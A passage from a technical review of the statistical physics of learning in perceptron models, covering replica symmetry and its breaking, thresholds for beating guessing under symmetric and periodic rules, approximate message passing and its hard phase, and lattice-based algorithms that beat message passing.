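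Cornacchia and colleagues observe that both values are slightly less than twice those for two classes, and relate this to the larger number of binary vectors that the student has to recover. Counting bits gives a more exact comparison. The three signs at one input have eight combinations, but all plus and all minus give the same differences, so the student has to learn 2.75 bits per input. A label with three possible values supplies at most 1.58 bits, so perfect generalisation needs at least 1.74 examples per input. The jump comes 41% above that minimum, compared with 25% above the minimum of 1 in the two-class binary perceptron.

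### Why replica symmetry holds for the Bayes-optimal learner

Replica symmetry requires the overlap between two random students to take the same value almost every time. This follows from Bayes' rule when the learner knows how the data were generated. The argument starts from the fact, noted earlier, that the teacher is one more draw from the posterior, which physicists call the Nishimori identity.

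*Overlap matrix concentration in optimal Bayesian inference* (2019) gives a proof in a few lines. Generating a teacher and then its data produces the same joint distribution as generating the data and then drawing the teacher from the posterior. In the second case, the teacher and the students are all draws from the same posterior, so exchanging the teacher with a student does not change their joint distribution.

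Under the replica-symmetric assumption, the table of overlaps generally has separate values for the overlap between two students and the overlap between a student and the teacher. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) explains that the Nishimori identities reduce this freedom by making those two values equal and setting a student's overlap with itself to the teacher's overlap with itself.

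They do not yet show that the overlap stays close to its average. *Sampling with flows, diffusion and autoregressive neural networks* (2023) argues that it does by supposing that the student also receives a weak noisy reading of every weight, with strength γ. The first derivative of the free entropy with respect to γ gives the average overlap, and the second gives the overlap's variance multiplied by d. The average overlap can only rise from 0 to 1, so its slope cannot be large over a whole range of γ, and the variance must vanish for almost every γ as d grows. Barbier and colleagues use this in their proof by adding readings so weak that they do not affect the free entropy in the limit.

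*Strong replica symmetry in high-dimensional optimal Bayesian inference* (2020) extends the result from pairs of students to larger groups, again with a small amount of extra information. So any fixed number of weights become independent in the posterior, on average. This is why a problem about a single weight can stand in for the whole network in the term ψ(r).

### Random labels and the failure of replica symmetry

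None of these arguments applies without a teacher. The best-known example is the storage problem, which is to find how many random labels a perceptron with binary weights can fit. Gardner and Derrida calculated a replica-symmetric answer of α = 4/π ≈ 1.27. This is impossible, because d binary weights cannot store more than d random bits.

Krauth and Mézard (1989), in *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings*, traced the error to the replica-symmetric solution. In that solution, the logarithm of the number of weight vectors that fit the training set becomes negative at α ≈ 0.83. This would mean fewer than one vector fits, but a typical training set that can be fitted has at least one. A standard test, which checks whether small departures from replica symmetry grow, does not detect this because the solution passes it until α ≈ 1.015.

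Krauth and Mézard divided the copies into groups and replaced the single overlap with two, one for pairs in the same group and a lower one for pairs in different groups. This pattern is called one-step replica symmetry breaking. In the solution they found, copies in the same group are identical, so each group is a single weight vector. They predicted a capacity of α ≈ 0.83, the point where the replica-symmetric count reaches one. Simulations of small networks at the time gave 0.75 ± 0.05.

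The same count also reaches one in the teacher-student problem, at α_IT. There the teacher always fits the data, so the maximum at q = 1 becomes the dominant one and the free entropy stays at −ln 2. With random labels no solution is guaranteed, and beyond 0.83 no weight vector fits. At that point two fitting vectors typically have an overlap of only about 0.56, so the count reaches one while the remaining vectors are still far apart, as in the teacher-student case.

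Proving the value 0.83 took much longer than proving the teacher-student formula. Ding and Sun established the lower bound, and Huang (2024), in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*, established the upper bound, but each result depended on a numerical condition that no one had verified rigorously. Shmalo (July 2026), in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, verified both conditions by computer, using interval arithmetic, which keeps guaranteed bounds on every rounding error. This completes the proof of Krauth and Mézard's prediction and puts the capacity at about 0.833079.

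### Students with the wrong assumptions

Replica symmetry can also fail when there is a teacher but the student's assumptions do not match it. When it fails, Advani and colleagues explain, the probability distribution breaks up into many separate regions, like valleys in a landscape, and the barriers between them grow without limit as the system grows. Two copies in the same valley have a higher overlap than two copies in different valleys, so a single number q no longer describes all the overlaps.

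Seung and colleagues found that this can happen when no student of the given design can reproduce the rule. *Unrealizable Learning in Feedforward Neural Networks* works through an example in which teacher and student both have binary weights but the student sees only some of the teacher's inputs. The missing inputs act as noise for the student, and the calculation needs corrections from one-step replica symmetry breaking.

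Training by loss minimisation is a separate case, because the student minimises a loss instead of sampling from the correct posterior. A convex loss has no separate valleys, and Cornacchia and colleagues prove the replica-symmetric predictions for convex losses with a strongly convex penalty on the weights. *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions* (2025) extends such proofs to some non-convex losses when a stability condition for replica symmetry holds.

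Outside that range, the theory is less complete. Montanari and Zhou (2026), in *Replica Symmetry Breaking and Algorithmic Thresholds in Empirical Risk Minimization*, study non-convex losses at sample ratios where there can be many good solutions far from one another. Their replica formula for the lowest achievable loss is still a conjecture, but they prove what loss and test error one message-passing algorithm achieves. In their simulations, gradient descent came close to those values. Both algorithms had a substantially higher test error than a Bayes-optimal algorithm that knew the true output rule.

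## Symmetric rules: the sample size needed to beat guessing

A student of the sign perceptron does better than guessing at any sample ratio α > 0. But a student of a symmetric rule, whose output stays the same when the weighted sum changes sign, may do no better than guessing until α passes a critical value. The teacher's weighted sum is z = w\*·x/√d. One symmetric rule outputs |z|. Another, the symmetric door, outputs +1 when |z| is larger than a cut-off K and −1 otherwise. With K = 0.6745, the two labels are equally common.

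No amount of data can distinguish w\* from −w\* under a symmetric rule, so finding either one counts as success. Below, "overlap" means |R|.

### Why there is no first clue

Under a symmetric rule, x and −x have the same label, and since they are equally likely, the average input for any given label is zero. Multiplying each input by its label and summing the results therefore fails to give a rough estimate of the teacher, although it does under the sign rule.

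The labels affect how widely the inputs spread along w\*. Over all inputs, z has a mean square of 1, but this rises to 1.86 among inputs that the door labels +1 and falls to 0.14 among those it labels −1. In every direction perpendicular to w\*, the mean square is 1 for both labels.

This second-order clue is very weak when the student's overlap R is small. With an overlap of 0.1, a student misclassifies 46.8% of new inputs under the sign rule and 49.8% under the door. The advantage over guessing is proportional to R under the sign rule and to R² under the door, so making the overlap ten times smaller shrinks the advantage tenfold under the sign rule but a hundredfold under the door.

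### The stability condition

Barbier and colleagues show that q = 0 solves the replica formula's two equations for q and r whenever the rule is symmetric and the prior has mean zero. Approximate message passing (AMP) follows the same equations by repeated substitution, so its result depends on whether a tiny positive q grows or shrinks.

Let A(y) be the amount by which the mean square of z among inputs with label y exceeds 1:

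A(y) = E[z² | y] − 1.

For weights with mean zero and mean square 1, the first equation becomes q ≈ r when both are small. The second becomes r ≈ α E[A(y)²] q. One round of substitution therefore multiplies q by α E[A(y)²], and the zero-overlap solution is stable when this factor is below 1. Written out with the output probabilities, the condition is

α ∫ [∫ (z² − 1) P_out(y | z) g(z) dz]² / [∫ P_out(y | z) g(z) dz] dy < 1,

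where g is the standard Gaussian density. The weak-recovery threshold for AMP is the sample ratio at which the left side reaches 1, or α_c = 1/E[A(y)²].

For the absolute-value rule, the output determines z², so A = z² − 1. The mean square of A is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, which gives α_c = 1/2.

For the door with K = 0.6745, A is ±4K g(K) = ±0.857, with the sign depending on the label. Its square is 0.735, so α_c ≈ 1.36. The door's threshold is higher because a yes-or-no label indicates z² only roughly.

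Below α_c, AMP stays at chance level. Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026) state more generally, in *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models*, that no efficient algorithm can beat guessing there when the rule is symmetric. Special methods for noise-free data are a known exception to limits of this kind. A learner with unlimited computing time can sometimes succeed below α_c, because a solution with a large overlap may have a higher free entropy than q = 0 even while q = 0 is stable. It never needs more samples than α_c implies, since above α_c q = 0 is no longer a maximum of the free entropy.

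Beating guessing is hard only because the student starts with zero overlap with w\*, so outside information about w\*, for example from a related task, can let it avoid the chance-level phase.

### Retarded learning

Physicists found this effect in the 1990s in a problem without labels and called it retarded learning, meaning delayed. The data points are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction except a hidden one, where the variance is 1 + A, and the learner has to find that direction. Replica calculations, including those of Biehl and Mietzner and of Reimann and Van den Broeck, predicted that no learner could make progress below a critical number of points per dimension.

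Herschkowitz and Opper (2001), in *Retarded Learning*, proved this without replicas. They compared the Bayes-optimal learner with a trivial predictor that assumes there is no hidden direction, and measured how well each predicts the data as they arrive. Up to α = 1/A², the optimal learner's total advantage per dimension vanishes as the dimension grows. A second bound shows the advantage is positive once α is large enough. For A = −0.5, the critical value is 4, which agrees with the replica result.

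In a simulation with 100 dimensions, a learner that picks the single most probable direction predicted worse than the trivial predictions until it had about 7.5 data points per dimension. This learner always commits to one direction, however weak the evidence, whereas the Bayes-optimal learner averages over all the directions that remain plausible.

The door rule combines two such problems. Along the hidden direction, A is 0.857 for its +1 inputs and −0.857 for its −1 inputs, so 1/A² is again 1.36 for both.

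### Phase retrieval

The absolute-value rule is a simplified form of phase retrieval, a problem in X-ray crystallography, microscopy and astronomy, where detectors record the intensity of a wave but not its phase. In the real-valued version, the missing phase is just a sign.

Mondelli and Montanari (2017) proved where the threshold lies for Gaussian inputs and a teacher whose direction is uniformly random, in *Fundamental Limits of Weak Recovery with Applications to Phase Retrieval*. In the limit of vanishing noise, no learner can beat guessing when α < 1/2, but a fast algorithm can whenever α > 1/2. With complex weights, the threshold is 1. They suggest this may be because each complex weight contains two unknown real numbers, while the number of measurements stays the same.

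The impossibility proof uses the entropy of the labels. Below the threshold, the entropy per label, given all the inputs, tends to the entropy of a single label on its own. The whole set of labels then looks almost as random as if there were no teacher.

The fast algorithm uses the spread of the inputs directly. It forms the matrix

(1/n) Σ T(y_μ) x_μ x_μᵀ,

where T is a function that gives each example a weight, and returns the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. If y is the squared weighted sum, the best choice is

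T(y) = (y − 1)/(y + √(2α) − 1).

The function gives positive weight to inputs with a large y because they tend to lie along ±w\*. It gives negative weight to inputs with a small y, which are nearly perpendicular to w\*, and these negative weights can be large in magnitude when α is near 1/2. Earlier methods used only non-negative weights, and Mondelli and Montanari's analysis implies that such methods cannot reach the ideal threshold.

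The choice of T also matters for inputs other than the random ones the theory assumes. In a test using simulated diffraction measurements of a photograph of Botticelli's *The Birth of Venus*, the new function gave a good estimate with four measurements per unknown. The earlier method needed twelve for a similar result.

In *Approximate Message Passing with Random Initialization for Phase Retrieval* (November 2026), Chen, Shen and Xu proved that AMP reaches the same threshold from a random start. Standard AMP theory covers only a fixed number of steps, which is too few here. A random start has an overlap of order 1/√d, and each step multiplies it by about √(2α) and adds a random perturbation that is initially of similar size. If α is above 1/2, the factor exceeds 1 and the overlap eventually grows exponentially. With a million weights, and ignoring the perturbations, the overlap takes about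 50 steps to grow from 0.001 to 0.1 at α = 0.6 and about 13 at α = 1.

For Gaussian weights, AMP's final overlap rises continuously from zero at α = 1/2 to about 0.92 just below a second threshold, α_AMP, where it jumps to 1. Barbier and colleagues put α_AMP at 1.128. A learner with unlimited computing time can recover the teacher starting at α_IT = 1.

The chance-level phase raises the number of examples AMP needs most when the teacher is sparse. If only a fraction κ of the weights are non-zero, Barbier and colleagues find α_IT = κ, the same as when the learner also sees the signs. But the stability condition depends only on the variance of the weighted sum, not on κ, so α_c for AMP remains 1/2. For a teacher with 5% non-zero weights, AMP therefore needs at least ten times as many examples as the information-theoretic minimum. When the signs are visible, AMP's threshold falls towards zero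 as κ does. These results assume that κ stays fixed as d grows.

### The door and the one-bit bound

With binary weights, the sign perceptron needs 1.249 examples per weight. Each label carries at most one bit, so the minimum is 1, but the sign perceptron needs more because the student can partly predict each new label. For the door rule with K = 0.6745, the student learns nothing useful before the threshold, so both labels stay equally likely given the earlier ones. Each label therefore supplies a full bit, and α_IT is exactly 1.

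The average survivor count is enough to confirm this, although it gave only an upper bound of 1.448 for the sign rule. At zero overlap, each example eliminates half of the students, so the expected number of survivors falls below one at α = 1. Students closer to the teacher fit each example more often, but there are too few of them to compensate. At overlap 0.5, the expected number of survivors at α = 1 is about exp(−0.03d).

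The optimal error therefore drops from 50% to zero at α = 1. Barbier and colleagues find that AMP does no better than chance until α_c ≈ 1.36 and generalises perfectly only above α_AMP ≈ 1.566. The range from α = 1 to 1.566 is a hard phase.

| Rule and weights | Any learner beats guessing | AMP beats guessing | Any learner perfect (α_IT) | AMP perfect (α_AMP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, binary | 0 | 0 | 1.249 | 1.493 |
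| Absolute value, Gaussian | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.128 |
| Door with K = 0.6745, binary | 1 | 1.36 | 1 | 1.566 |

The order of the door's thresholds depends on the cut-off K. At K = 1, only 32% of labels are +1, so a label carries at most 0.90 bits and perfect generalisation needs at least 1.11 examples per weight. The stability condition gives α_c ≈ 0.93, so AMP acquires a positive overlap with fewer examples than any learner needs to generalise perfectly.

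Barbier and colleagues also trained an ordinary neural network with two hidden layers on door labels. In principle, two hidden units are enough to represent the rule, one for each of the planes at z = K and z = −K. The network learned the rule only approximately, even with far more examples and iterations than AMP needs. Unlike AMP, it was not given the output function in advance.

### Rules for which no fixed sample ratio is enough

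If E[z² | y] equals 1 for every label, the second-order clue also vanishes and the formula for α_c gives infinity. Mondelli and Montanari constructed such a rule with two possible outputs and showed that a learner with unlimited computing time still needs only a finite α.

Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, classify rules by the order of the first available clue. They use the Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another when z is Gaussian. Up to constant factors, the first four are

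z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and z⁴ − 6z² + 3.

The information exponent is the smallest k ≥ 1 for which the label is correlated with the k-th polynomial. The generative exponent is the smallest k ≥ 1 for which the average of the k-th polynomial, given the label, is not always zero. This exponent is the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can produce, so it never exceeds the information exponent.

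The rule y = z³ − 3z has an information exponent of 3 but a generative exponent of 1. The generative exponent is lower because |y| exceeds 2 only when |z| does, and y and z then have the same sign. A learner can therefore discard every example with |y| ≤ 2, which leaves about 5% of them, and treat the rest as sign-perceptron data.

| Output rule | Information exponent | Generative exponent |
|---|---|---|
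| sign(z) | 1 | 1 |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 |
| \|z\| or z² | 2 | 2 |
| z times independent Gaussian noise | infinite | 2 |
| z² exp(−z²) | 4 | 4 |

In the last row, each label is compatible with two magnitudes of z, one below 1 and one above. Their probabilities make the average of z² exactly 1 for every label, so no transformation of the labels correlates with z².

With a generative exponent of 1, a learner can beat guessing at any positive α. With an exponent of 2, α must exceed a finite threshold α_c. For an exponent k above 2, Damian and colleagues prove that two broad classes of fast algorithm need on the order of d^(k/2) examples: those that use the data only through noisy averages, and those that compute low-degree polynomials in the data. They also give an efficient algorithm that succeeds with that many examples. Exhaustive search needs only about d examples.

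For k = 4 and 1,000 weights, d^(k/2) is a million examples, or a thousand per weight, up to a constant factor. The number of examples per weight grows with the number of weights, so no fixed α is enough for these algorithms.

Smooth rules exist with every exponent, even with noise in the labels. Defilippis and colleagues describe those with exponents above 2 as mostly fine-tuned examples, which fits the exact cancellation that z² exp(−z²) requires. But rules with an exponent of 2 can also be hard to learn under strong noise, with large gaps between what is possible with the data and what fast algorithms achieve, according to *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026).

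Defilippis and colleagues study rules that add up functions of several weighted sums. Each term has its own hidden direction and a smaller coefficient than the one before, so each direction has its own threshold. If the coefficients fall as 1/i, the i-th direction becomes detectable at a sample size proportional to i², so detecting the tenth takes about a hundred times as many examples as detecting the first. The learning curve is therefore a series of plateaus and drops.

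### Gradient descent near zero overlap

Online gradient descent changes the weights slightly after each example and then discards the example. For rules with information exponent k above 2, it needs about d^(k−1) examples, up to logarithmic factors. Wei, Damian and Lee (2026) credit this result to Ben Arous and colleagues (2021) in *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging*.

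A rough calculation explains the power of d. With step size η and a weight vector of length 1, each example raises the overlap R by about ηR^(k−1) on average. The update also adds noise in all d directions, so rescaling the vector to length 1 reduces the overlap by about η²dR. At the starting overlap of 1/√d, the gain exceeds the loss only if η is below about d^(−k/2). With steps that small, doubling the overlap takes about d^(k−1) examples.

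For k = 4 this is d³ samples, while the best efficient algorithms need d². Joshi, Koubbi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition*, attribute the gap to the lengths of the inputs. In high dimension all Gaussian inputs have nearly the same length, and length alone gives no information about the teacher. Rescaling every input to a common length barely changes how gradient descent behaves. But the lower-order clues cancel exactly only when averaged over all lengths, so a weak first- or second-order clue remains among inputs of a particular length.

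Joshi and colleagues show that any algorithm in their framework that ignores the lengths takes at least order d^k time. A spectral method that uses the lengths needs d^(k/2) examples, and its running time is d^(k/2+1) up to a logarithmic factor. For k = 4, that is d³ steps instead of d⁴.

Gradient descent can also learn the rule from d^(k/2) examples if it runs on a smoothed loss, averaged over nearby weight vectors. Wei and colleagues found that explicit smoothing is unnecessary. They reuse a fixed training set and add so much noise to the updates that the weight vector moves almost at random and its overlap with the teacher stays near zero. When k is odd, the weight vector's average over time still points towards the teacher, but a final stage of ordinary online gradient descent is needed to reduce the number of examples to d^(k/2). When k is even, this average cancels, so the algorithm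 averages the products of pairs of weights and takes the leading eigenvector of the resulting matrix.

The analysis assumes the labels have already been transformed so that the information exponent equals the generative exponent. Wei and colleagues conjecture that ordinary small-batch gradient descent could match this rate without added noise, because it is already noisy.

### A periodic rule that makes continuous weights jump

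A rule can delay learning without being symmetric. Benatti, Gharahi and colleagues (2026), in *Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron*, published in November 2026, study the output

y = sign(sin(λz)),

which divides the inputs into parallel stripes with alternating labels. A higher frequency λ makes the stripes narrower, and as λ goes to zero the rule becomes the ordinary sign perceptron. The model describes a simple quantum circuit, but a classical computer can simulate it, and the effect comes entirely from the periodic output. Teacher and student both have continuous weights.

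This rule changes sign with z, so its generative exponent is 1 and a student can beat guessing at any positive α. For large λ, however, the overlap is tiny at first. For small α it is roughly (16/π²) λ² exp(−λ²) α, which at λ = 3 is only 0.0018α.

Continuous weights give the sign perceptron a smooth learning curve. With the periodic rule, the replica formula predicts a first-order transition once λ exceeds about 1.944. At λ = 3 it occurs at α ≈ 3.21:

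| | Just below the transition | Just above |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.0058 | 0.9684 |
| Error of a Gibbs student | 0.49999 | 0.1915 |

The jump occurs because the stripes make partial alignment almost useless. At λ = 3, a student with an overlap of 0.5 still errs on 49.5% of new inputs, compared with 33.3% under the sign rule, because a moderate error in direction puts most inputs in effectively random stripes. The posterior therefore moves directly from nearly unaligned students to closely aligned ones. Unlike a binary student, the aligned student still makes errors, but its error rate continues to fall smoothly as α grows.

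The sample ratio at the transition grows only logarithmically with λ. To generalise, the student has to locate the teacher to within about one stripe, which takes about ln λ nats per weight, and each label supplies at most ln 2 nats. AMP needs far more samples because it depends on the tiny initial clue. For large λ, it remains near chance up to a sample ratio of about 0.41 exp(λ²)/λ⁴, which gives about 41 at λ = 3.

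Benatti and colleagues list a proof of the replica formula for their model as an open problem. But the theorem of Barbier and colleagues allows inputs of ±1 and output functions with jumps, so it covers a closely related model that has independent Gaussian weights instead of a weight vector of fixed length.

Far above the transition, the Gibbs error approaches 0.625/α for every λ, as in the sign perceptron. Narrower stripes make each label more informative about the teacher's direction, but they make predictions more sensitive to errors in estimating it, and the two effects cancel.

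## The gap between enough data and an efficient algorithm

The replica formula gives the error of a learner that weighs every possible student, of which there are 2^d when the weights are binary. Approximate message passing (AMP) makes repeated passes through the data and reaches the same error for most values of the sample ratio α. In the binary sign perceptron, AMP has a higher error when α is between about 1.249 and 1.493, even though that many examples are enough to determine the teacher.

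### One round of approximate message passing

AMP keeps an estimate ŵᵢ of each teacher weight and a variance vᵢ that measures how uncertain the estimate is. It also keeps one correction h_μ for each example. In the version that Barbier and colleagues analyse, each round has four steps.

1. AMP predicts the weighted sum for every example: ω_μ = x_μ·ŵ/√d − V h_μ. Here V is the average of the variances, and h_μ comes from the previous round.
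2. It compares the prediction with the label. Knowing the label shifts the expected weighted sum, and the new h_μ is this shift divided by V. Under the sign rule, h_μ = y_μ g(u)/(√V Φ(u)) with u = y_μ ω_μ/√V. This is close to zero if AMP already predicted the label confidently, and large if it predicted the wrong one.
3. It combines the corrections into a reading of each weight, bᵢ = ŵᵢ + (1/r) Σ_μ x_μi h_μ/√d, where r is the sum of the squared corrections divided by d.
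4. It treats bᵢ as the teacher's weight plus Gaussian noise of variance 1/r, and applies Bayes' rule with the prior. For binary weights, this gives ŵᵢ = tanh(r bᵢ) and vᵢ = 1 − ŵᵢ².

In the first round all the estimates are zero, so every correction is 0.80 times the label. The reading is therefore proportional to the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label. This simple rule already does better than guessing in the sign perceptron. Later rounds give more weight to the examples that AMP still gets wrong.

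The term −V h_μ in the first step prevents the algorithm from counting the label of example μ twice. The estimates already depend on that label, so without the term the prediction for example μ would look better than it is. With the term, the errors in the readings behave like fresh Gaussian noise in every round, which makes the algorithm's progress predictable.

### State evolution

Let q_t be the inner product of the estimates with the teacher's weights after round t, divided by d. For large d it follows two scalar equations, known as state evolution:

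r_t = 2αΨ′(q_{t−1}) and q_t = 2ψ′(r_t).

Without the iteration indices, these are the two equations obtained by setting the derivatives of the replica formula to zero. AMP can therefore converge only to a stationary point of that formula.

When there are several such solutions, AMP converges to the one with the smallest q, even if comparing their free entropies would show that one with a larger q is optimal. This happens because AMP starts at q = 0 and both equations give a larger output for a larger input, so q rises towards the first solution and cannot pass it.

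In the binary sign perceptron at α = 1.4, for example, the first round gives q ≈ 0.51. Further rounds raise q to 0.79, where it stops increasing and the error is 15%. The teacher, at q = 1, is also a solution and has a higher free entropy. By the same equations, AMP would reach it only if it started with q above about 0.95.

### The hard phase of the binary perceptron

Solving state evolution at several sample ratios gives the following errors.

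| α | AMP's final q | AMP's error | Optimal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1.3 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0 |
| just below 1.493 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0 |
| above 1.493 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Up to α_IT ≈ 1.249, AMP does as well as any learner. The optimal error then drops to zero, while AMP's continues to decline gradually. At α_AMP ≈ 1.493 the poor solution disappears and AMP can reach q = 1. The range between these two thresholds is the hard phase. For 10,000 weights, it runs from about 12,490 to 14,930 examples, so AMP needs about 20% more data than a learner with unlimited computation. Just above α_AMP, AMP is also slow, because q barely rises with each iteration near the value where the poor solution used to be.

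Barbier and colleagues note that an early replica study had already found the value α = 1.493, without connecting it to any algorithm. Another early study argued that poor metastable states last at least until α ≈ 1.628 and speculated that random sampling would get stuck below that value. Arai, Ohzeki and Tanaka (2021), in *Teacher-student learning for a binary perceptron with quantum fluctuations*, explain both values by showing that the poor solution lasts until about 1.492 under replica symmetry and until 1.628 with one step of replica symmetry breaking. AMP follows the replica-symmetric equations, so it succeeds from α = 1.493, which may be much lower than the α needed by methods that change a few weights at a time. One such method is simulated annealing, which samples students at a gradually falling temperature and easily gets stuck in this problem.

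Not every rule has a hard phase. For sparse Gaussian weights under the sign rule, Barbier and colleagues find that AMP reaches the optimal error at every α. The rule max(0, z) outputs the weighted sum z when it is positive and zero otherwise. With this rule and sparse weights, a learner with unlimited computation needs twice as many examples as it would if it were given every weighted sum exactly. About half of the outputs are zero. These zeros do not lower that learner's threshold, but they help AMP, which needs less than twice as many examples as it would with exact sums.

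### General-purpose methods on the same data

Barbier and colleagues gave the same kind of data to two widely used methods.

The first was the hand-tuned logistic regression mentioned earlier. With a binary teacher, it did not reach perfect generalisation anywhere near AMP's threshold.

The second was the neural network that learned the symmetric door only approximately. It had 2,500 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units, so the first layer alone had 160,000 weights, compared with the teacher's 2,500. Training lasted 1,000 passes through the data and used dropout, which switches off a random fifth of the units at each step to limit overfitting. Barbier and colleagues tried many variations and found that dropout helped considerably, while extra layers made no difference. Longer training helped most, because the network stayed at chance level for a long time before improving.

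With a symmetric door, AMP cannot leave a starting point of exactly zero overlap. The researchers therefore ran AMP with a very slightly asymmetric door, with cut-offs at −0.674489 and 0.6745.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of computational limits, because both standard methods also lacked the prior, and the neural network had to learn the form of the rule.

### Algorithms that search for a binary student

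AMP's estimates lie between −1 and +1 until it has found the teacher. Other algorithms look directly for binary weights that fit every example. *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues, 2015) lists four that work in large networks.

Reinforced belief propagation uses a close relative of AMP and adds a term that feeds each weight's previous estimate back into the next one. This gradually pushes every weight towards +1 or −1. Reinforced Max-Sum does the same, but its messages track the best configuration for each value of a weight instead of its probability. *A Max-Sum algorithm for training discrete neural networks* (Baldassi and Braunstein, 2015) found that reinforced Max-Sum fits about as many random labels as reinforced belief propagation but needs more updates as the network grows.

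The other two algorithms, SBPI (stochastic belief-propagation-inspired learning) and CP+R, are much simpler. In SBPI, each weight is the sign of a hidden odd integer. After a wrong answer, every hidden integer moves by two in the direction that favours the correct label. After a barely correct answer, some of the hidden integers whose weights supported it move further from zero, which makes those weights less likely to flip later. CP+R keeps the first rule and replaces the second with random reinforcement.

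In *Generalization learning in a perceptron with binary synapses*, Baldassi (2012) calculated how SBPI learns when every example is new and is discarded after use. SBPI finds the teacher after on the order of d√(log d) examples. Without the reinforcement rule, the algorithm did not converge in the time studied. Since √(log d) grows with d, SBPI has no fixed threshold in α in this setting, but it does not need to store the training set.

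With a stored training set, Baldassi and colleagues report that all four algorithms perform well except when α is between about 1 and 1.5. Below this window, the algorithms find one of the many students that fit the examples, but it still makes errors on new inputs. Above it, only the teacher fits, so finding a student that fits means perfect generalisation. The upper edge is close to AMP's threshold. The lower edge is below α_IT, and between the two the algorithms fail even though exponentially many students fit the examples. AMP avoids this problem because it averages over students and does not need to find one.

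In simulations with 10,001 weights and 100 training sets at each sample ratio, SBPI found students with a lower generalisation error than typical students that fit the data. Baldassi and colleagues explain this by the geometry of the fitting students. Almost all of them, like the teacher, are isolated, with no other fitting student nearby. A tiny minority lie in dense clusters, where changing a few weights usually gives another fitting student. The algorithms end up in these clusters, whose students generalise better. According to the replica calculation, the structure connecting the clusters breaks up at α ≈ 1.1, near the lower edge of the window.

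The same four algorithms also fall short of the limit when the labels are random. Binary weights can store about 0.833 random labels per weight, but the algorithms reach between 0.69 and 0.75. Baldassi and Braunstein report about 0.74 for reinforced belief propagation, from simulations with up to a million weights. *Rare dense solutions clusters in asymmetric binary perceptrons* (2025) gives the best results as 0.75 and occasionally 0.77.

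*Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*, from 2025, gives the same window of 1 to 1.5 and applies the idea of dense clusters to recurrent networks, in which neurons feed back into one another. Its training method lets the network settle under the influence of an input and its label, then strengthens the resulting state. Networks with up to thousands of hidden neurons learned a harder version of a standard set of handwritten digits this way. The result does not narrow the window, because this task differs from recovering a teacher.

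### Is the hard phase hard for every efficient algorithm?

Barbier and colleagues conjecture that no efficient algorithm beats AMP in the hard phase. The evidence for this consists of proofs about particular classes of algorithm.

First-order methods, such as gradient descent, use the data only by repeatedly multiplying the table of inputs by vectors and applying simple functions to the results. Chen and colleagues cite proofs that, for several estimation problems, AMP is the best method in broad classes of first-order methods for any fixed number of rounds. A better method would have to use the data in some other way, or take a number of rounds that grows with the network.

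A second class is stable algorithms, whose output changes only slightly when the training set changes slightly. *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* (Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2025) explains how the geometry of the students that fit the data can make these algorithms fail. Suppose that any two such students are either very similar or very different. If the examples are then replaced one at a time until the training set is entirely new, a stable algorithm's output drifts gradually away from its original answer, so at some point its overlap with that answer must be intermediate. No student that fits the data has such an overlap, so the algorithm fails at that point. The full argument uses groups of students and compares solutions of different training sets. It applies to AMP and many other methods.

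Benedetti and colleagues apply this to a striped rule like the periodic one described earlier, but with binary weights. As the stripes get narrower, the sample ratio at which the gap appears approaches zero, and the ratio at which message passing recovers the teacher grows without limit. They suggest using such perceptrons in cryptography, because it is easy to compute the labels from the weights but apparently hard to recover the weights from the labels.

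*Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026) states a related limit in its title. But isolation alone cannot explain the hard phase, because the teacher is just as isolated above α = 1.493, where AMP finds it.

Stronger evidence would be a link to a problem that researchers already believe is hard for every algorithm. Benedetti and colleagues describe such a link for a related storage problem, in which binary weights must keep every weighted sum within a narrow band around zero. When the band extends 0.01 on either side of zero, suitable weights exist up to about 0.15 inputs per weight, but the best guaranteed algorithm works only up to the order of 0.0001. An algorithm that found suitable weights much beyond that limit would also solve worst-case lattice problems. These problems ask for very short vectors in a regular grid of points, and much of modern cryptography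 relies on them. No such link is described for the sign perceptron with a teacher.

General results about computational difficulty do not settle whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for the hard phase. Finding binary weights that fit an arbitrary training set is NP-complete, but this result concerns the worst training sets, whereas the hard phase concerns typical ones. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, 2026) reports that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted in October 2026. The refutation shows that an algorithm can solve even the worst cases of the logic problem 3-SAT in less than exponential time, but it does not show that a polynomial-time algorithm exists for typical training sets in the hard phase.

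### Lattice methods can beat message passing

The best counter-evidence comes from noiseless problems with real-valued outputs. Under the absolute-value rule with Gaussian weights, AMP needs 1.128 examples per weight to generalise perfectly. Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021) showed in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* that an efficient algorithm can do this with d + 1 examples for d weights, which removes the hard phase. For 1,000 weights, that is 1,001 examples instead of about 1,128.

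The method recovers the missing signs. Any d + 1 inputs in d dimensions satisfy a linear relation Σ c_μ x_μ = 0, and its coefficients are easy to calculate. Taking the inner product with the teacher's weights gives

Σ c_μ s_μ |z_μ| = 0,

where s_μ is the unknown sign of each weighted sum. The products c_μ|z_μ| are known, so the task is to find signs that make a sum of known numbers vanish. The LLL algorithm, named after Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász, finds fairly small whole-number coefficients that do this. It treats the possible coefficients as points of a lattice and looks for a short vector. If the numbers are precise enough, the only small coefficients that work are the missing signs or a multiple of them. Ordinary linear equations then give the teacher.

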